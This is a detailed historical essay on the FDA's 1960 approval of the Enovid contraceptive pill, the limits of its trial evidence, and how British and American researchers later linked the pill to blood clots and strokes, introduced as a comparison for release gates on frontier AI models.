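# The 1960 approval of the birth control pill and whether frontier AI releases should wait for long-term harm data

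## What was known about the pill when it was approved in 1960?

The pill, or combined oral contraceptive, is a tablet containing an oestrogen and a progestogen, two kinds of hormone that together prevent ovulation. The first brand was Enovid, made by the Chicago company G. D. Searle, and the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it final approval as a contraceptive on 23 June 1960. Millions of healthy women went on to take the pill, often for years, and nobody in 1960 could know what years of use would do to them. Companies that build artificial intelligence now face a similar choice when they decide whether to release a new system to millions of people. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. A release gate is a condition that a company must meet before it gives more users access to a model. A longer-horizon harm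 is one that appears only after months or years of use, or only when very many people use the product. The history of the pill, starting with the information the FDA had in 1960, bears on whether release gates for frontier models should wait for evidence about longer-horizon harms.

### The law of 1938

Searle needed premarket approval, meaning a regulator's permission based on submitted evidence, before it could sell the drug at all. Congress created this requirement in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, after a liquid sulfa medicine containing a chemical relative of antifreeze killed more than a hundred people. The Act required a maker to show that a new drug was safe for its intended use, but not that it worked. Congress added that second requirement in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Under the 1938 law, a drug was approved automatically if the FDA failed to act on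 its application in time, as Meadows recounts in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (2006).

The FDA had sixty days to review an application, though complex reviews often ran well past that. *Women's Trials* (Junod and Marks, 2002), the fullest account of how the system handled Enovid, draws on Searle's original application and British archives. Suzanne White Junod was the FDA's historian and the agency helped fund the research, which is relevant when the two defend its decision. The FDA ran no trials of its own and relied on what the company sent. In 1958 its medical director told Congress that he had three full-time physicians to review every new drug in the country, plus four part-timers who were just finishing their hospital training.

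Congress had written the law to cover any product that affects the structure or function of the body, so it applied to contraceptives even though pregnancy is not a disease. But the law regulated companies, not doctors, so once a drug was on sale for one purpose, a physician could prescribe it for any other.

### Two approvals, three years apart

That gap between what a company may claim and what a doctor may prescribe shaped how the pill reached the market. In 1957 Searle applied to sell Enovid for menstrual disorders, infertility and endometriosis, a painful growth of uterine tissue outside the uterus. The application did not mention contraception, although newspapers and scientists had been discussing that possible use for some time. The contraceptive trials had only just begun, and companies routinely won approval for a few uses of a new hormone and added others later. Katharine McCormick,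 the heiress who paid for much of the research, was happy to treat the menstrual use as a "stepping stone".

The FDA approved this first application on 10 June 1957, within the sixty days. It restricted treatment to three or four months, or ten at most for endometriosis. Six weeks later Searle wrote to doctors that Enovid would inhibit ovulation if they chose to use it that way, and that it was safe for this purpose in the short term.

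The usual estimate is that more than 500,000 women in the United States had taken Enovid on these terms by 1959, but that figure is uncertain. The Science Museum in London puts the number in the tens of thousands, and Junod and Marks warn that off-label prescribing makes any count difficult. By either estimate, far more women had taken Enovid by 1959 than any trial had enrolled, and the law did not require Searle or the FDA to find out what happened to them.

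According to Higgins's *Enovid*, Searle applied for approval of Enovid as a contraceptive in July 1959. The application contained twenty volumes of clinical data and was the largest the FDA had ever received. The agency gave it to José DeFelice, an obstetrician-gynaecologist who had not yet finished his residency. Officials said they would judge only medical safety. Because they knew their own expertise was limited, they sent a questionnaire in February 1960 to 75 obstetrician-gynaecologists at leading medical schools, asking them to evaluate Enovid's potential safety as a contraceptive.

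Many of the specialists who replied to the survey were favourable, based on what they had seen of the drug over short periods, mostly in women with endometriosis or a history of miscarriage. They disagreed about whether doctors should give such hormones to pregnant women, a question that had little to do with the application. The survey provided almost no useful evidence about healthy women taking the drug for years, because hardly any of the respondents could have observed such women.

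Edward Tyler's opinion counted for more. He ran the Planned Parenthood clinic in Los Angeles and had treated nearly 200 patients with Enovid and similar drugs, some for as long as two years. He had no stake in any one formulation, unlike Gregory Pincus, the biologist who had developed Enovid as a contraceptive and led the main trials. In October 1958 Tyler told a medical committee in New York that he had serious doubts. He reported that 30 to 40 per cent of his patients had abnormal bleeding and that many were gaining a pound or two a month, with swelling in the face, hands and feet. Biopsies from two women showed changes that looked like early menopause. He also feared lasting damage to the uterus.

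By early 1960 Tyler had changed his mind. In an interview that was the last step of the review, he told an FDA official that his concerns had been resolved and that he was still using Enovid in his practice. It is less clear what resolved them. Junod and Marks found that regulators' worries about long use by healthy women also faded between 1959 and 1960, and that the surviving records do not explain why.

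The pill received final approval on 23 June 1960. Anniversary articles usually date the approval to 8 or 9 May, when the official record lists the application as only "conditionally approved". The condition was clerical, since Searle still had to submit some revised labelling. This was not conditional approval in today's sense, which means permission to sell on incomplete evidence, with duties such as further studies or limits on use.

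### Eight hundred woman-years

Searle's case for the 10-milligram tablet rested on 897 women in six sets of trials. The company added up their experience in woman-years. A woman-year is one woman followed for one year, or several women whose time under observation adds up to one year. Junod and Marks reproduce the totals from the company's own leaflet:

| Investigators and place | Women | Woman-years | Menstrual cycles | Cycles per woman, where listed |
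|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, Garcia, Pincus and Paniagua (Puerto Rico, Haiti, Massachusetts, New York) | 364 | 421.7 | 5,483 | 66 women: 24–38 |
| Laraque and Nicola (Haiti) | 121 | 77.4 | 1,007 | 64 women: 9–12 |
| Pendleton (Puerto Rico) | 181 | 151.5 | 1,970 | 80 women: 12–21 |
| Morris (Fitzsimons Army Hospital) | 47 | 15 | 196 | 47 women: 1–10 |
| Banks, Rutherford and Coburn (Seattle) | 20 | 9 | 120 | 20 women: 6 |
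| Tyler (Los Angeles) | 164 | 127 | 1,651 | 70 women: 12–22 |
| Total | 897 | 801.6 | 10,427 | |

Participants had taken the pill for an average of a little under eleven months (woman-years divided by the number of women). Only the 66 women in the top row had reached 24 cycles, or not quite two years.

The trials set out to test whether Enovid prevented pregnancy, and they had enough data to show that it did so better than anything else available. Women who missed no tablets had 0.2 pregnancies per 100 woman-years, compared with 7.7 for those who missed one to five and 43.3 for those who missed six or more. The data also showed that women who stopped taking it after many months could still have normal pregnancies, though there had been real concern that they might not.

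The FDA considered the pill's effectiveness even though the law did not require it to. Pregnancy and childbirth carry medical risks, so a drug that reliably prevented them could count as protective. Junod (1998), in *FDA's Approval of the First Oral Contraceptive, Enovid*, argues that the pill met the safety standard because it worked so well. This reasoning is sound, but it is weaker for a woman who would otherwise have used a diaphragm, and the FDA did at first ask what the pill offered over existing methods. Searle replied that it was "certainly more esthetic" and could not fail mechanically. Comparing the risks of the pill with those of pregnancy was also uneven in a way nobody could have fixed in 1960, because doctors had known the dangers of childbirth for centuries but knew only those harms of the pill that had already appeared.

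No clots had turned up among the 897 women studied. British researchers later estimated that about one user in 2,000 suffered a thromboembolism (a blood clot that forms in a vessel and may travel to block another, for example in the lungs or brain) serious enough to need hospital care. At that rate, 897 women would have had less than half a case. A single case would have proved little anyway, because nobody knew how often healthy young women developed clots without the pill. At the same rate, the half a million women taking Enovid for menstrual disorders would have had up to 250 cases, though surely fewer because their courses of treatment were short. So there may well have been enough users by 1959 to reveal the danger, but these women were not in a study.

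Adding up woman-years made it look as if women had taken the pill for longer than they had. The sociologist Nelly Oudshoorn objected that the large totals hid how few women had taken it for long. Junod and Marks accept that the method masked drop-outs and may have misled the public, but they deny any intent to deceive, because researchers had measured contraceptives this way since the 1930s. Both points can be true. Woman-years work well for measuring pregnancy rates, where one month of exposure is much like another, but very badly for detecting slow harms. A hundred women who take the pill for one month each add up to more than eight woman-years, but their data can't show what happens to a woman in her eighth year on the pill.

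### The figure of 132

Most popular accounts cite a much smaller number. The journalist Morton Mintz, whose book *The Pill: An Alarming Report* came out in 1969, told the public that the pill had been tested on only 132 women. That figure includes only the women who had taken Enovid continuously for at least a year in contraceptive trials, not everyone in the trials. It appeared in a memo by the head of the FDA's drug division, and the commissioner, George Larrick, cited those cases as the basis for his approval. The FDA kept company applications secret, even from Congress, and did not publicly explain the number when senators held hearings on the pill at the end of the decade.

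The figure of 132 long-term users is also inexact. The rows in Searle's table add up to 216 women with twelve cycles or more, and Pincus later spoke of 260 women on whom tests were complete. Some of the difference may come from how a year (strictly, thirteen cycles) or continuous use was defined. Junod and Marks say only that it is unclear from the records how the confusion arose.

Searle tested the pill on almost seven times as many women as the 132 sometimes claimed. This helps the FDA's case less than it might seem to, because evidence of long-term harm depends on the number of long-term users, which was between 100 and 300 by any count. Junod and Marks judge that 132 women were probably enough to answer the questions people were asking at the time, except about long-term cancer risk. Detecting unexpected risks required more women.

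### Side effects as nuisances

Women in the trials reported nausea, headaches, swollen breasts, depression, abdominal cramps, lethargy, bleeding between periods and weight gain. Searle assured its researchers that the nausea would pass and that antacids would relieve it. American physicians found that at least 20 per cent of their patients had nausea, that it did not always go away, and that antacids did not help.

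Many women in the trials stopped taking the pill because of side effects, including at least 20 per cent in Puerto Rico and 66 per cent in Los Angeles, where Tyler ran the trial. *More Than a Way Station* (Lankford, 2021), a history of the Puerto Rican trials, reports that 438 women had taken Enovid at Río Piedras, the first large site, by November 1958, and 227 of them had stopped. Of these, 126 left by choice. The researchers removed most of the others because they had moved away, become pregnant or separated from their husbands, or because they or their husbands had been sterilised. The team kept recruiting, so about 130 women were taking the pill in any given month, though the members of the group changed over time.

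FDA officials didn't consider any of this a safety problem. They reasoned that the hormones mimicked early pregnancy, which explained the symptoms, and that women who felt really ill stopped taking the pill and recovered. If side effects drove customers away, Searle could reformulate its product. Officials treated depression the same way as nausea. This reasoning is defensible for symptoms that a woman can recognise and connect to the tablet, but stopping when she feels ill doesn't protect her from a harm that gives no warning symptoms.

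Edris Rice-Wray, the physician who ran the Río Piedras trial, told Pincus that 17 per cent of the women had complained and that the 10-milligram dose caused "too many side reactions to be generally acceptable", according to PBS's *The Puerto Rico Pill Trials*. Pincus and his clinical partner, the gynaecologist John Rock, had seen far fewer complaints among their patients in Boston and thought that many of the Río Piedras complaints were psychosomatic. Higgins describes an experiment Pincus ran in 1957 to test this. One group of women took the drug after being warned about side effects, a second received the same warning but took a placebo, and a third took the drug with no warning. The placebo group reported side effects, while the unwarned group reported very few.

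Pincus concluded that the drug did not cause many of the complaints. The experiment suggests that warnings produce complaints, but it is much weaker evidence that the drug was not responsible, because a woman who has heard nothing about side effects may also not think to report them. Suggestion also does not easily explain why two thirds of the women in a Los Angeles trial dropped out.

PBS reports that three women died while taking part in the trials and that nobody investigated whether the pill was responsible. The journalist Erin Blakemore also reports three deaths and adds that doctors performed no autopsies; Higgins mentions two deaths without autopsies. No one can now say what killed these women, and it may have had nothing to do with Enovid. But a sudden death in a young woman was the one kind of event in these trials that might have pointed to clots, and the researchers did not investigate.

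Junod writes that nobody anticipated blood clots when the pill was approved. However, staff at the Río Piedras trial measured the clotting time of participants' blood when they came in for examination, according to a passage Lankford quotes from the trial's own publication. This may have been routine laboratory work, and there is no sign that anyone was looking for clots in veins.

### The two-year limit

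People did consider cancer as a long-term danger. Scientists knew that oestrogens could cause cancer under certain conditions. The FDA's pharmacologists declared Enovid safe based on animal studies, but noted a possible small risk from its oestrogen and told the reviewers to consider it carefully. The gynaecologists the agency consulted were mostly unconcerned.

The FDA would not recommend Enovid for longer than the period for which it had data, so it said doctors should prescribe the drug to any one woman for no more than two years. This was an exposure cap, a limit on how many people may use a product, or for how long, while evidence is collected. Officials also considered the politics, and expected that a restriction would "allay any severe criticism" from people who opposed selling a contraceptive at all. An FDA advisory committee remarked in 1965 that oral contraceptives might be the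 only class of drugs with such a time limit on the label.

The recommended two-year limit on use had little effect in practice. Physicians were free to ignore it, and a woman who reached two years could go to another doctor or switch to another brand. By 1965 there were at least seven brands on the market. Demand was also high. According to Time magazine, 400,000 women asked their doctors about a prescription in the first year. By the end of 1964, more than four million had used Searle's pill.

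The two-year limit was also poorly suited to the fear of cancer that prompted it. Cancers take decades to develop, so watching women for two years would not have revealed a cancer risk. At best, the limit could have reduced the harm if the pill did cause cancer. It did not protect women from blood clots, which could occur long before the two years were up.

The FDA did not require a follow-up study when it approved the pill in June 1960. Officials described the limit on exposure as a safeguard until longer-term results came in, but they did not require anyone to collect specified evidence by a set date. Searle also did not have to report regularly on how the drug was doing once it was on sale; companies were first required to do so under a 1962 law.

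### Britain's lower dose

In 1960, Britain did not require medicines to be approved before sale, so Searle could legally have sold the pill there without showing the evidence to anyone. The Medical Research Council, the main public funder of clinical trials, had declined in 1956 to sponsor any monitoring of the new drug because the subject was too politically and morally sensitive.

In Britain, a charity called the Family Planning Association ran the clinics that gave most contraceptive advice, since few ordinary doctors would offer it. The clinics dispensed only products on the association's Approved List. In 1957 the association set up a Council for the Investigation of Fertility Control to test oral contraceptives. The council tried each product on rats and mice, and then on five to ten women, usually hospital patients. If that went well, it moved to a group of 25, then to a larger trial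 that was supposed to include at least 100 women for at least six months. Searle began selling its British version, Conovid, in late 1960, but could not supply it through the clinics until the council finished testing it in June 1961.

Conovid contained 5 milligrams, half the American dose. The council had designed its trials to find the lowest dose that worked, and because it ran them itself, it could see that women tolerated the smaller tablet better. The FDA, by contrast, had made Searle win approval for the 10-milligram tablet first. Searle had asked it to consider 10, 5 and 2.5 milligrams together, but the lower doses caused more bleeding between periods, and reviewers feared this meant that women were still ovulating. One Searle executive protested that he found it impossible to understand "how one increases danger by reducing the dose". He had a commercial motive, since a smaller dose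 cost less to make, but his objection was reasonable. The FDA's caution was still consistent with its own reasoning that the pill was safer than pregnancy, which held only if the pill prevented pregnancy.

A manufacturing mistake showed how little anyone understood the pill. In an early British trial, women who were taking their pills as directed began to get pregnant because the maker had mislabelled the drug and they were receiving a third of the intended oestrogen. Researchers had at first regarded the oestrogen in Enovid as a contaminant, but it turned out to be essential to stopping ovulation. British investigators later suspected that it also contributed to blood clots.

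The British council had little trial data of its own when it put Conovid on the Approved List. Junod and Marks report that only 91 women had taken the pill in the council's trial, though at least 300 were continuing, and the council relied on the American results for the rest. It also asked an outside expert, Georgina Bonser, about cancer. She advised that doctors could justify long-term use for medical reasons "but not for social reasons", because any cancers would take 15 to 25 years to appear. The council approved the pill anyway, but it set up routine cervical and breast screening for women on the pill in the association's clinics and kept reviewing products after approving them. Although it was a voluntary body with no legal powers, it came closer than the FDA to making follow-up a condition of approval.

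### What the women in Puerto Rico knew

The largest trials took place in Puerto Rico, an American territory with legal birth control clinics and a government that worried about population growth. In 1956 a social worker, Iris Rodríguez, went door to door in two new public housing developments in Río Piedras and interviewed about two hundred families. She introduced herself as the executive secretary of the Family Planning Association, a private body with no connection to the government, and explained that it helped parents have children when they wanted them. Women who agreed received bottles of pills and instructions. Another 125 women, who served as a comparison group, were told only that the interview was about family size.

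Critics regard this as exploitation. According to PBS, the women knew that the drug prevented pregnancy, but not that they were in a clinical trial, that the pill was experimental or that it might be dangerous. Lankford also thinks participants probably did not know the drug was still in development. She cautions against applying today's rules of informed consent to a period when those rules were still taking shape, but insists that the imbalance of power between researchers and women was real. Even then, the newspaper *El Imparcial* attacked the trial as a colonial scheme for population control, and some women dropped out.

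In an interview with Carstens in *Birth of The Pill, 1956–1960*, the historian Margaret Marsh, a biographer of Rock, gives a more mixed view. She says that the women did consent, but that historians are not entirely sure what the researchers told them. She thinks it is patronising to portray the women as ignorant dupes. Many wanted smaller families so that they could provide for the children they had. One had ten children and a husband who wanted sex every day, and the pill gave her some control without a confrontation. The common alternatives on the island were sterilisation and abortion. Junod similarly writes, in an article carried by the Puerto Rico Herald, that many women joined eagerly. Marsh is far more critical of an earlier trial, in which Pincus gave the hormones to patients at a Massachusetts psychiatric hospital. She calls it completely unethical because those women could not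 consent.

A woman can want a contraceptive badly, though, and still not know that she is helping to test its safety. This matters for the evidence as well as the ethics, because participants who thought they were taking an established medicine had less reason to mention symptoms such as an odd pain in the leg. Researchers who attributed complaints to nerves also had less reason to record them.

### Were the trials good enough?

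The writer Linda Grant has called the trials "the poorest-conducted, most cursory" of any drug the FDA ever licensed. Junod and Marks respond by comparing Enovid with other drugs of the period. The FDA approved the tranquilliser Librium in February 1960 on data from 1,163 patients, whose complaints ranged from eczema to heroin addiction. Only three had epilepsy, and the file did not make clear how long any individual had taken the drug. Several other medicines of the period later left the market after causing liver damage or blood disorders, and the maker of one cholesterol drug had falsified its animal studies. By comparison, Enovid looks well tested. Its reviewers took far longer than sixty days, consulted widely, and imposed a time limit that hardly any other drug carried.

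This answers Grant by showing that the FDA scrutinized the pill before approving it and that her superlative is wrong. It does much less to show that the evidence was adequate, because the standard of the day was developed for drugs given to sick people, who have something to gain from a risky treatment and usually stop when they get better. Healthy women were going to take Enovid for years. The regulators saw that difference and set the two-year limit because of it, but they had no established method for studying the risks of such use. Junod and Marks concede that the review would almost certainly have been more thorough after 1962.

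By 1965 the FDA wanted trials of at least 1,000 women before it would consider a new oral contraceptive. This rule was stricter, but the trials were still too small to reliably detect the most important danger, serious blood clots. If one in 2,000 users had a serious clot, a trial of 1,000 women would more often than not have found none.

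## How were blood clots and stroke traced to the pill, and why did it take so long?

Searle's own trials would probably have missed the clots even if every doctor involved had been looking for them. At the later British rate of one hospital admission per 2,000 users a year, the expected number of cases in the trials' 801.6 woman-years was 0.4. If cases occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e^−0.4, or 67 per cent.

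Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out what a result of zero cases like this one excludes. If nobody has the event in N woman-years, the true rate is unlikely to be higher than 3/N, because at that rate the expected number of cases is three and the chance of seeing none is e^−3, or about 5 per cent. For Searle's 801.6 woman-years, the limit is about one in 267 a year. The trials could therefore rule out a pill that put one user in 100 in hospital every year, but they were compatible with a clot rate seven times the real one. To rule out a rate of one in 2,000 a year, Searle would have needed 6,000 woman-years without a clot.

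Even if a trial found a clot, doctors could not have told from that trial whether the pill had caused it. Researchers did not answer that question until 1967.

### The first reports

In November 1961 the *Lancet* published a letter from W. M. Jordan, a doctor in Suffolk, about a patient who developed a clot while taking Searle's drug. Accounts of the case differ. Junod and Marks describe a young woman who died, while the 2021 review *Combined Oral Contraceptives and Venous Thromboembolism* describes a 40-year-old taking Enovid for endometriosis. If the review is right, the first warning came from a patient taking the drug for its older medical use rather than for contraception.

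Within a month the FDA's Los Angeles office telephoned Washington about two deaths in local hospitals that might involve Enovid. The agency and Searle both followed up the cases reported in the area. José DeFelice, who had reviewed the pill in 1960, wrote on 29 January 1962 that he could only note the deaths and wait. He was inclined to agree with Searle that the women "only happened to be taking the drug", and he deferred action until more data came in.

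DeFelice's decision was easier to defend than it sounds. About one American woman in 100,000 aged 20 to 44 died of a clot of this kind in 1961, according to the death rates that Frederiksen and Ravenholt compiled in *Thromboembolism, Oral Contraceptives, and Cigarettes* (1970). If 400,000 women were on the pill, about four of them would have died of such a clot that year even without it, so two deaths in one city proved very little. The weak part of the decision was the plan to wait for data, because nobody was running a study that could show how many clots to expect, and investigating the women who had clots could not supply that number.

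By August 1962 the FDA knew of 26 women with clots in their veins, six of whom had died. At a conference on 10 September, Searle reported 132 cases and nine deaths (the match with the 132 long-term users in the trials is a coincidence). On 29 November Heino Trees, an official in the FDA's new drugs division, told the commissioner that cases had more than doubled since the conference and deaths had tripled.

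Reports can multiply like this because a drug is hurting more people, because more people are taking it, or because doctors have heard what to look for. In 1962 sales were climbing and the *New York Times* had covered the clots in August, so at least two of these explanations applied. Trees still wrote that deaths among healthy women in their early twenties had confirmed his opinion that "this drug is a causative factor", and that he knew of no convincing evidence to the contrary. DeFelice, who worked for the same agency and had the same kind of evidence, presumed coincidence until someone showed otherwise, while Trees presumed the drug was to blame. Trees turned out to be right, but the evidence on file could not have proved it.

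The FDA then began a more detailed investigation and commissioned new studies, but it did not take the pill off the market. Doctors across the country received a warning letter in early 1963.

### Why the reports could not settle it

In 1963 the FDA issued an advisory report on about 350 cases of clotting in women on Enovid. The report had no figure for how often clots occurred in women who were not taking the drug, so it compared only deaths. It estimated 12.1 deaths per million users a year, compared with 8.4 per million among women in general. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. It also depended on doctors having reported every death among users, which they had no particular reason to do.

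Companies kept bringing out new brands with different hormones and lower doses, so investigators could not tell whether the trouble lay with one brand or with all of them. Some early reports also confused clots in inflamed veins with clots in veins that were not inflamed. And many physicians suspected that the alarm was due more to the recent thalidomide disaster than to any harm from the pill.

In 1965 the FDA set up its first permanent advisory committee, a group of obstetricians and gynaecologists, and asked it to look at the pill. Its report came out in August 1966, and Time's *Contraception* described the reasoning. About 17 women in every million died each year of a clot with no other apparent cause. Some five million American women were on the pill, so about 85 of them would have been expected to die this way in 1965. The committee could find only 13.

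Taken literally, this meant that the pill prevented clots. The committee favored the explanation that doctors had failed to mention the pill when they reported deaths, but it could not rule out a protective effect. It could check for underreporting by looking at breast cancer, which was common enough that hundreds of users should have had it, but FDA files contained only one case. Sobel, an FDA official, wrote in *The Role of Epidemiology in the Regulation of Oral Contraceptives* (1984) that the agency's own reporting system had contributed little in the early years, but that the case reports doctors published in journals had been invaluable as a first alarm.

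British figures from about the same time suggest how bad the American reporting was. British doctors had reported ten deaths from clots in women with no recognised predisposing condition, among an estimated 400,000 users. That is 25 per million, nearly ten times the American figure of 2.6. The pills were similar, so most of the gap must have come from differences in reporting. Some people suggested that American doctors had grown afraid of being sued.

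The committee concluded that it had no adequate data proving the pill unsafe, which a spokesman described as a yellow light, not a green one. It also recommended that the FDA drop its time limit on use, by then four years. The members thought the rule unenforceable and unfair to poor women, who got their pills from clinics and could not easily change doctors. The FDA agreed and dropped the limit about eight months before the first firm results on clots.

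National death statistics did not help either. A British member of Parliament asked how many women of fertile age had died of thrombosis each year. Hansard's *Thrombosis deaths of women* records 732 deaths in England and Wales in 1956, rising to 978 in 1965, an increase of 31 per cent after allowing for population. But the rate among men of the same age, who were not taking the pill, rose by nearly 36 per cent.

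These figures could hardly have revealed the problem. British investigators later estimated that the pill caused three extra deaths a year per 100,000 users, or about 12 among 400,000 users. The national total had changed by 68 between 1958 and 1959, before anyone in Britain was taking the pill as a contraceptive. The table also combined heart attacks and strokes with clots in the veins. Frederiksen and Ravenholt counted only deaths from vein clots and their consequences, and found that the rate among American women aged 20 to 44 had risen by 105 per cent between 1961 and 1966, compared with 47 per cent among men. They saw a similar divergence in the British data.

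Britain's Committee on Safety of Drugs, created after thalidomide, got its first real hint by splitting up the deaths in the same way. In the year to August 1965 it received reports of 16 deaths from clots among pill users, when 13 would have been expected from national rates. Chance alone would produce a total that high about one time in four. But eight of the 16 women had died of pulmonary embolism, a clot that lodges in the lungs, when only two such deaths were expected. Chance would produce that about one time in 900, although this slightly overstates the evidence because the committee had looked at more than one kind of clot. The committee decided to investigate every death from thrombosis or embolism among British women of child-bearing age in 1966.

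### Starting from the patients

British researchers ran three studies at once. The Committee on Safety of Drugs looked at deaths, the College of General Practitioners at patients seen by family doctors, and the Medical Research Council at women admitted to hospital. The investigation of deaths began on 1 January 1966. On 4 April 1967 the Minister of Health, Kenneth Robinson, told Parliament that women on the pill had a slightly higher risk of clots, though nobody could yet give a precise figure (Hansard, 1967). His advisers saw no reason to withdraw the pill as long as women could get it only on prescription and doctors knew of the danger.

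The hospital study is the clearest example of how researchers got around the missing background rate. Martin Vessey and Richard Doll used a case-control study, which compares past exposure in people who have a condition with past exposure in similar people who do not. Doll had already used the method in 1950 to link smoking with lung cancer. He and Vessey found women who had been in hospital with a clot and asked whether they had been taking the pill in the month before they fell ill, so they did not have to follow thousands of healthy women and wait for clots. For each woman with a clot, they asked two other hospital patients the same question. If the pill had nothing to do with clots, the two groups should have used it about equally often.

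In the first batch, 26 of 58 women with clots had been taking the pill, compared with 10 of 116 controls. The final results are in *Investigation of relation between use of oral contraceptives and thromboembolic disease* (1969):

| | Took the pill in the month before | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a clot in a deep vein or the lungs | 42 | 42 | 84 |
| Controls | 23 | 145 | 168 |

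Among the patients, the odds of having taken the pill were even, at 42 to 42. Among the controls, they were 23 to 145, or about 0.16. Dividing the first by the second gives a crude odds ratio of 6.3. Because the condition is so rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so women on the pill were about six times as likely to have a clot. A simple calculation gives a wide 95 per cent range of roughly 3.4 to 11.6, but even the lower end is more than three times the risk for women not on the pill.

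This took interviews with 252 women. At one admission per 2,000 pill users a year, researchers would have had to follow pill users for about 84,000 woman-years to see 42 clots, and they would also have needed a comparison group.

A case-control study can mislead if the two groups differ in some other way that matters, or if doctors diagnose the condition more readily in users. Vessey and Doll checked for both problems. The patients with clots were about ten pounds heavier than the controls, whether or not they took the pill, so weight could not explain the link with the pill. Smoking habits were similar in the patients and controls from 1967. The most serious worry was that doctors who had read about the pill and clots would be quicker to send a user with a sore leg to hospital. Vessey and Doll found that admissions had risen in step with use of the pill, and saw no sign that publicity had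 affected them. This makes such bias less likely but does not rule it out.

They also found that the risk did not depend on how long a woman had been taking the pill. A two-year or four-year limit on use would therefore have reduced the number of clots only by reducing the number of women taking the pill at any one time.

Vessey and William Inman, of the Committee on Safety of Drugs, estimated about three extra deaths per 100,000 users a year. Junod and Marks give the figures by age as one in 67,000 for younger women and one in 25,000 for those over 35. Frederiksen and Ravenholt, who worked for the American government's foreign aid agency, reached a similar number by a different method. They assumed that without the pill women's death rates would have risen only as fast as men's, and attributed the whole difference to the pill. That gave 3.6 deaths per 100,000 users, or 171 American women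 in 1966. They called this an upper limit because women's smoking habits had also been changing and doctors had become more alert to clots.

The same pair reexamined Vessey and Doll's data and noticed that 16 of the 42 pill users with clots smoked at least 15 cigarettes a day, compared with 3 of the 23 pill users among the controls. They suggested that smoking and the pill might multiply each other's effects. Vessey and Doll thought it more likely that the difference was due to chance, or that smokers had for a time been quicker to take up the pill. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 15 times, so neither side could settle the question with so few women.

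### Stroke and heart attack

The hospital study also contained the first solid evidence on stroke. Of 19 women who had had a cerebral thrombosis (a clot in an artery supplying the brain), 11 had been taking the pill, compared with the 3.5 Vessey and Doll would have expected from the controls. In the United States, the Collaborative Group for the Study of Stroke in Young Women reported case-control findings in 1973 and 1975. The 1975 study compared pill use among women aged 15 to 44 who had and had not had a stroke, and included strokes caused by bleeding as well as clots. About a third of the women had high blood pressure, so researchers could examine whether the pill was especially dangerous for them.

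That question is still open. Losada-Trujillo, Estrada-Orozco and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and effectiveness of hormonal vs non-hormonal or no contraception in women*, screened more than 32,000 records for evidence about women with high blood pressure and kept 17 studies, including the one from 1975. They found weak evidence that the combined pill raises these women's risk of a bleeding stroke by about 64 per cent, and they judged the evidence on strokes caused by clots very uncertain. Even for a drug as heavily studied as the pill, researchers have few cases once they ask about a particular group of women.

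The link to heart attacks took longer to find. Of Vessey and Doll's 17 patients with a coronary thrombosis, two had been taking the pill, close to the 2.1 expected if it had no effect. They concluded that their evidence did not point to the pill as a cause. But 17 patients were too few to rule out a doubled risk, which would have raised the expected number of users to only three or four, and they could easily have seen two by chance. Mann and Inman (1975), in *Oral contraceptives and death from myocardial infarction*, investigated 219 deaths from heart attack in women under 50. The women who died had been significantly more likely to be on the pill than living women of the same age from the same practices. Mann and Inman had no information on smoking, a serious gap in a study of heart attacks. Even so, the pill had been on sale for fifteen years before this evidence of its effect on the heart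 emerged.

### The oestrogen dose

Once doctors knew that the pill caused clots, they still had to find out which pills were worst. Vessey and Doll had seen no difference between brands, but they had only 42 users spread over many products, so they could hardly have detected one. Between January 1965 and June 1969, the Committee on Safety of Drugs received more than 1,300 reports of clots in which the doctor named the brand.

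Voluntary reports had been useless for finding out whether the pill caused clots, because nobody knew how many cases went unreported. They worked much better for comparing one pill with another. The committee used each brand's share of sales to calculate how many reports it should have had if all brands were equally risky. In 1968, doctors sent in 75 reports of non-fatal clots in the lungs among women on combined pills. The brand Ovulen had 22 per cent of the market, so it should have accounted for about 17 of these reports, but it accounted for 26. This method needs no background rate, and under-reporting doesn't distort the comparison as long as doctors under-report all brands equally.

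In April 1970 the committee and colleagues in Sweden and Denmark published the results. The British figures for combined pills are below, arranged by type and daily dose of oestrogen. A ratio of 1 means a group of pills had as many reports as expected from its sales.

| Oestrogen and dose (micrograms) | Fatal lung clots, reported | Fatal lung clots, expected | All vein clots, ratio | Strokes, ratio |
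|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mestranol 150 | 6 | 2.2 | 1.83 | 3.21 |
| Mestranol 100 | 32 | 20.9 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Mestranol 75–80 | 7 | 7.3 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Mestranol 50 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.13 | 0.51 |
| Ethinyloestradiol 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.91 | no reports |
| Ethinyloestradiol 50 | 12 | 25.9 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Pills with more oestrogen tended to have more reports, and the pattern was clearest for the most serious events. The Swedish and Danish data on vein clots followed much the same trend. But one combination had fewer reports than others with the same oestrogen dose, and another had more, so the progestogen probably mattered too.

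The version of Enovid that the FDA approved in 1960 contained 150 micrograms of mestranol, which puts it in the top row. The British did not know the pill could cause clots when they started with half that dose, but the lower dose probably prevented clots in some women. American women waited two more years for the FDA to approve a 5-milligram version.

### Withdrawal in Britain, a leaflet in America

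The British government decided in 1969, before the full analysis was in print, to phase out the pills with the most oestrogen. American companies went on selling them into the 1980s, while American regulators concentrated on telling women about the risks. *Not just a statistic* (Marks, 1999) attributes the difference to each country's research traditions as well as its law, medicine and politics.

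In 1969 the FDA's advisory committee finished a second study of the pill, which took 18 experts three years and cost $200,000. The committee concluded, as Time put it, that the pill was safe for the vast majority of women. That was true, with three extra deaths per 100,000 users a year, and it gave American regulators reason to feel reassured. But a woman deciding whether to take the pill might still have wanted to know about those deaths, and doctors in the 1960s often didn't mention them.

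Two journalists made this a public issue. Morton Mintz attacked the original approval, and Barbara Seaman published *The Doctors' Case Against the Pill* in 1969. By the end of that year Senator Gaylord Nelson had called for hearings on whether women knew enough about the risks and whether the pill should stay on sale. The witnesses were doctors, scientists, officials and people from the drug companies, and none of them was there as a patient. Women's liberation groups protested outside, told the FDA on placards to feed the pill to its guinea pigs, and demanded new hearings centred on women taking the drug.

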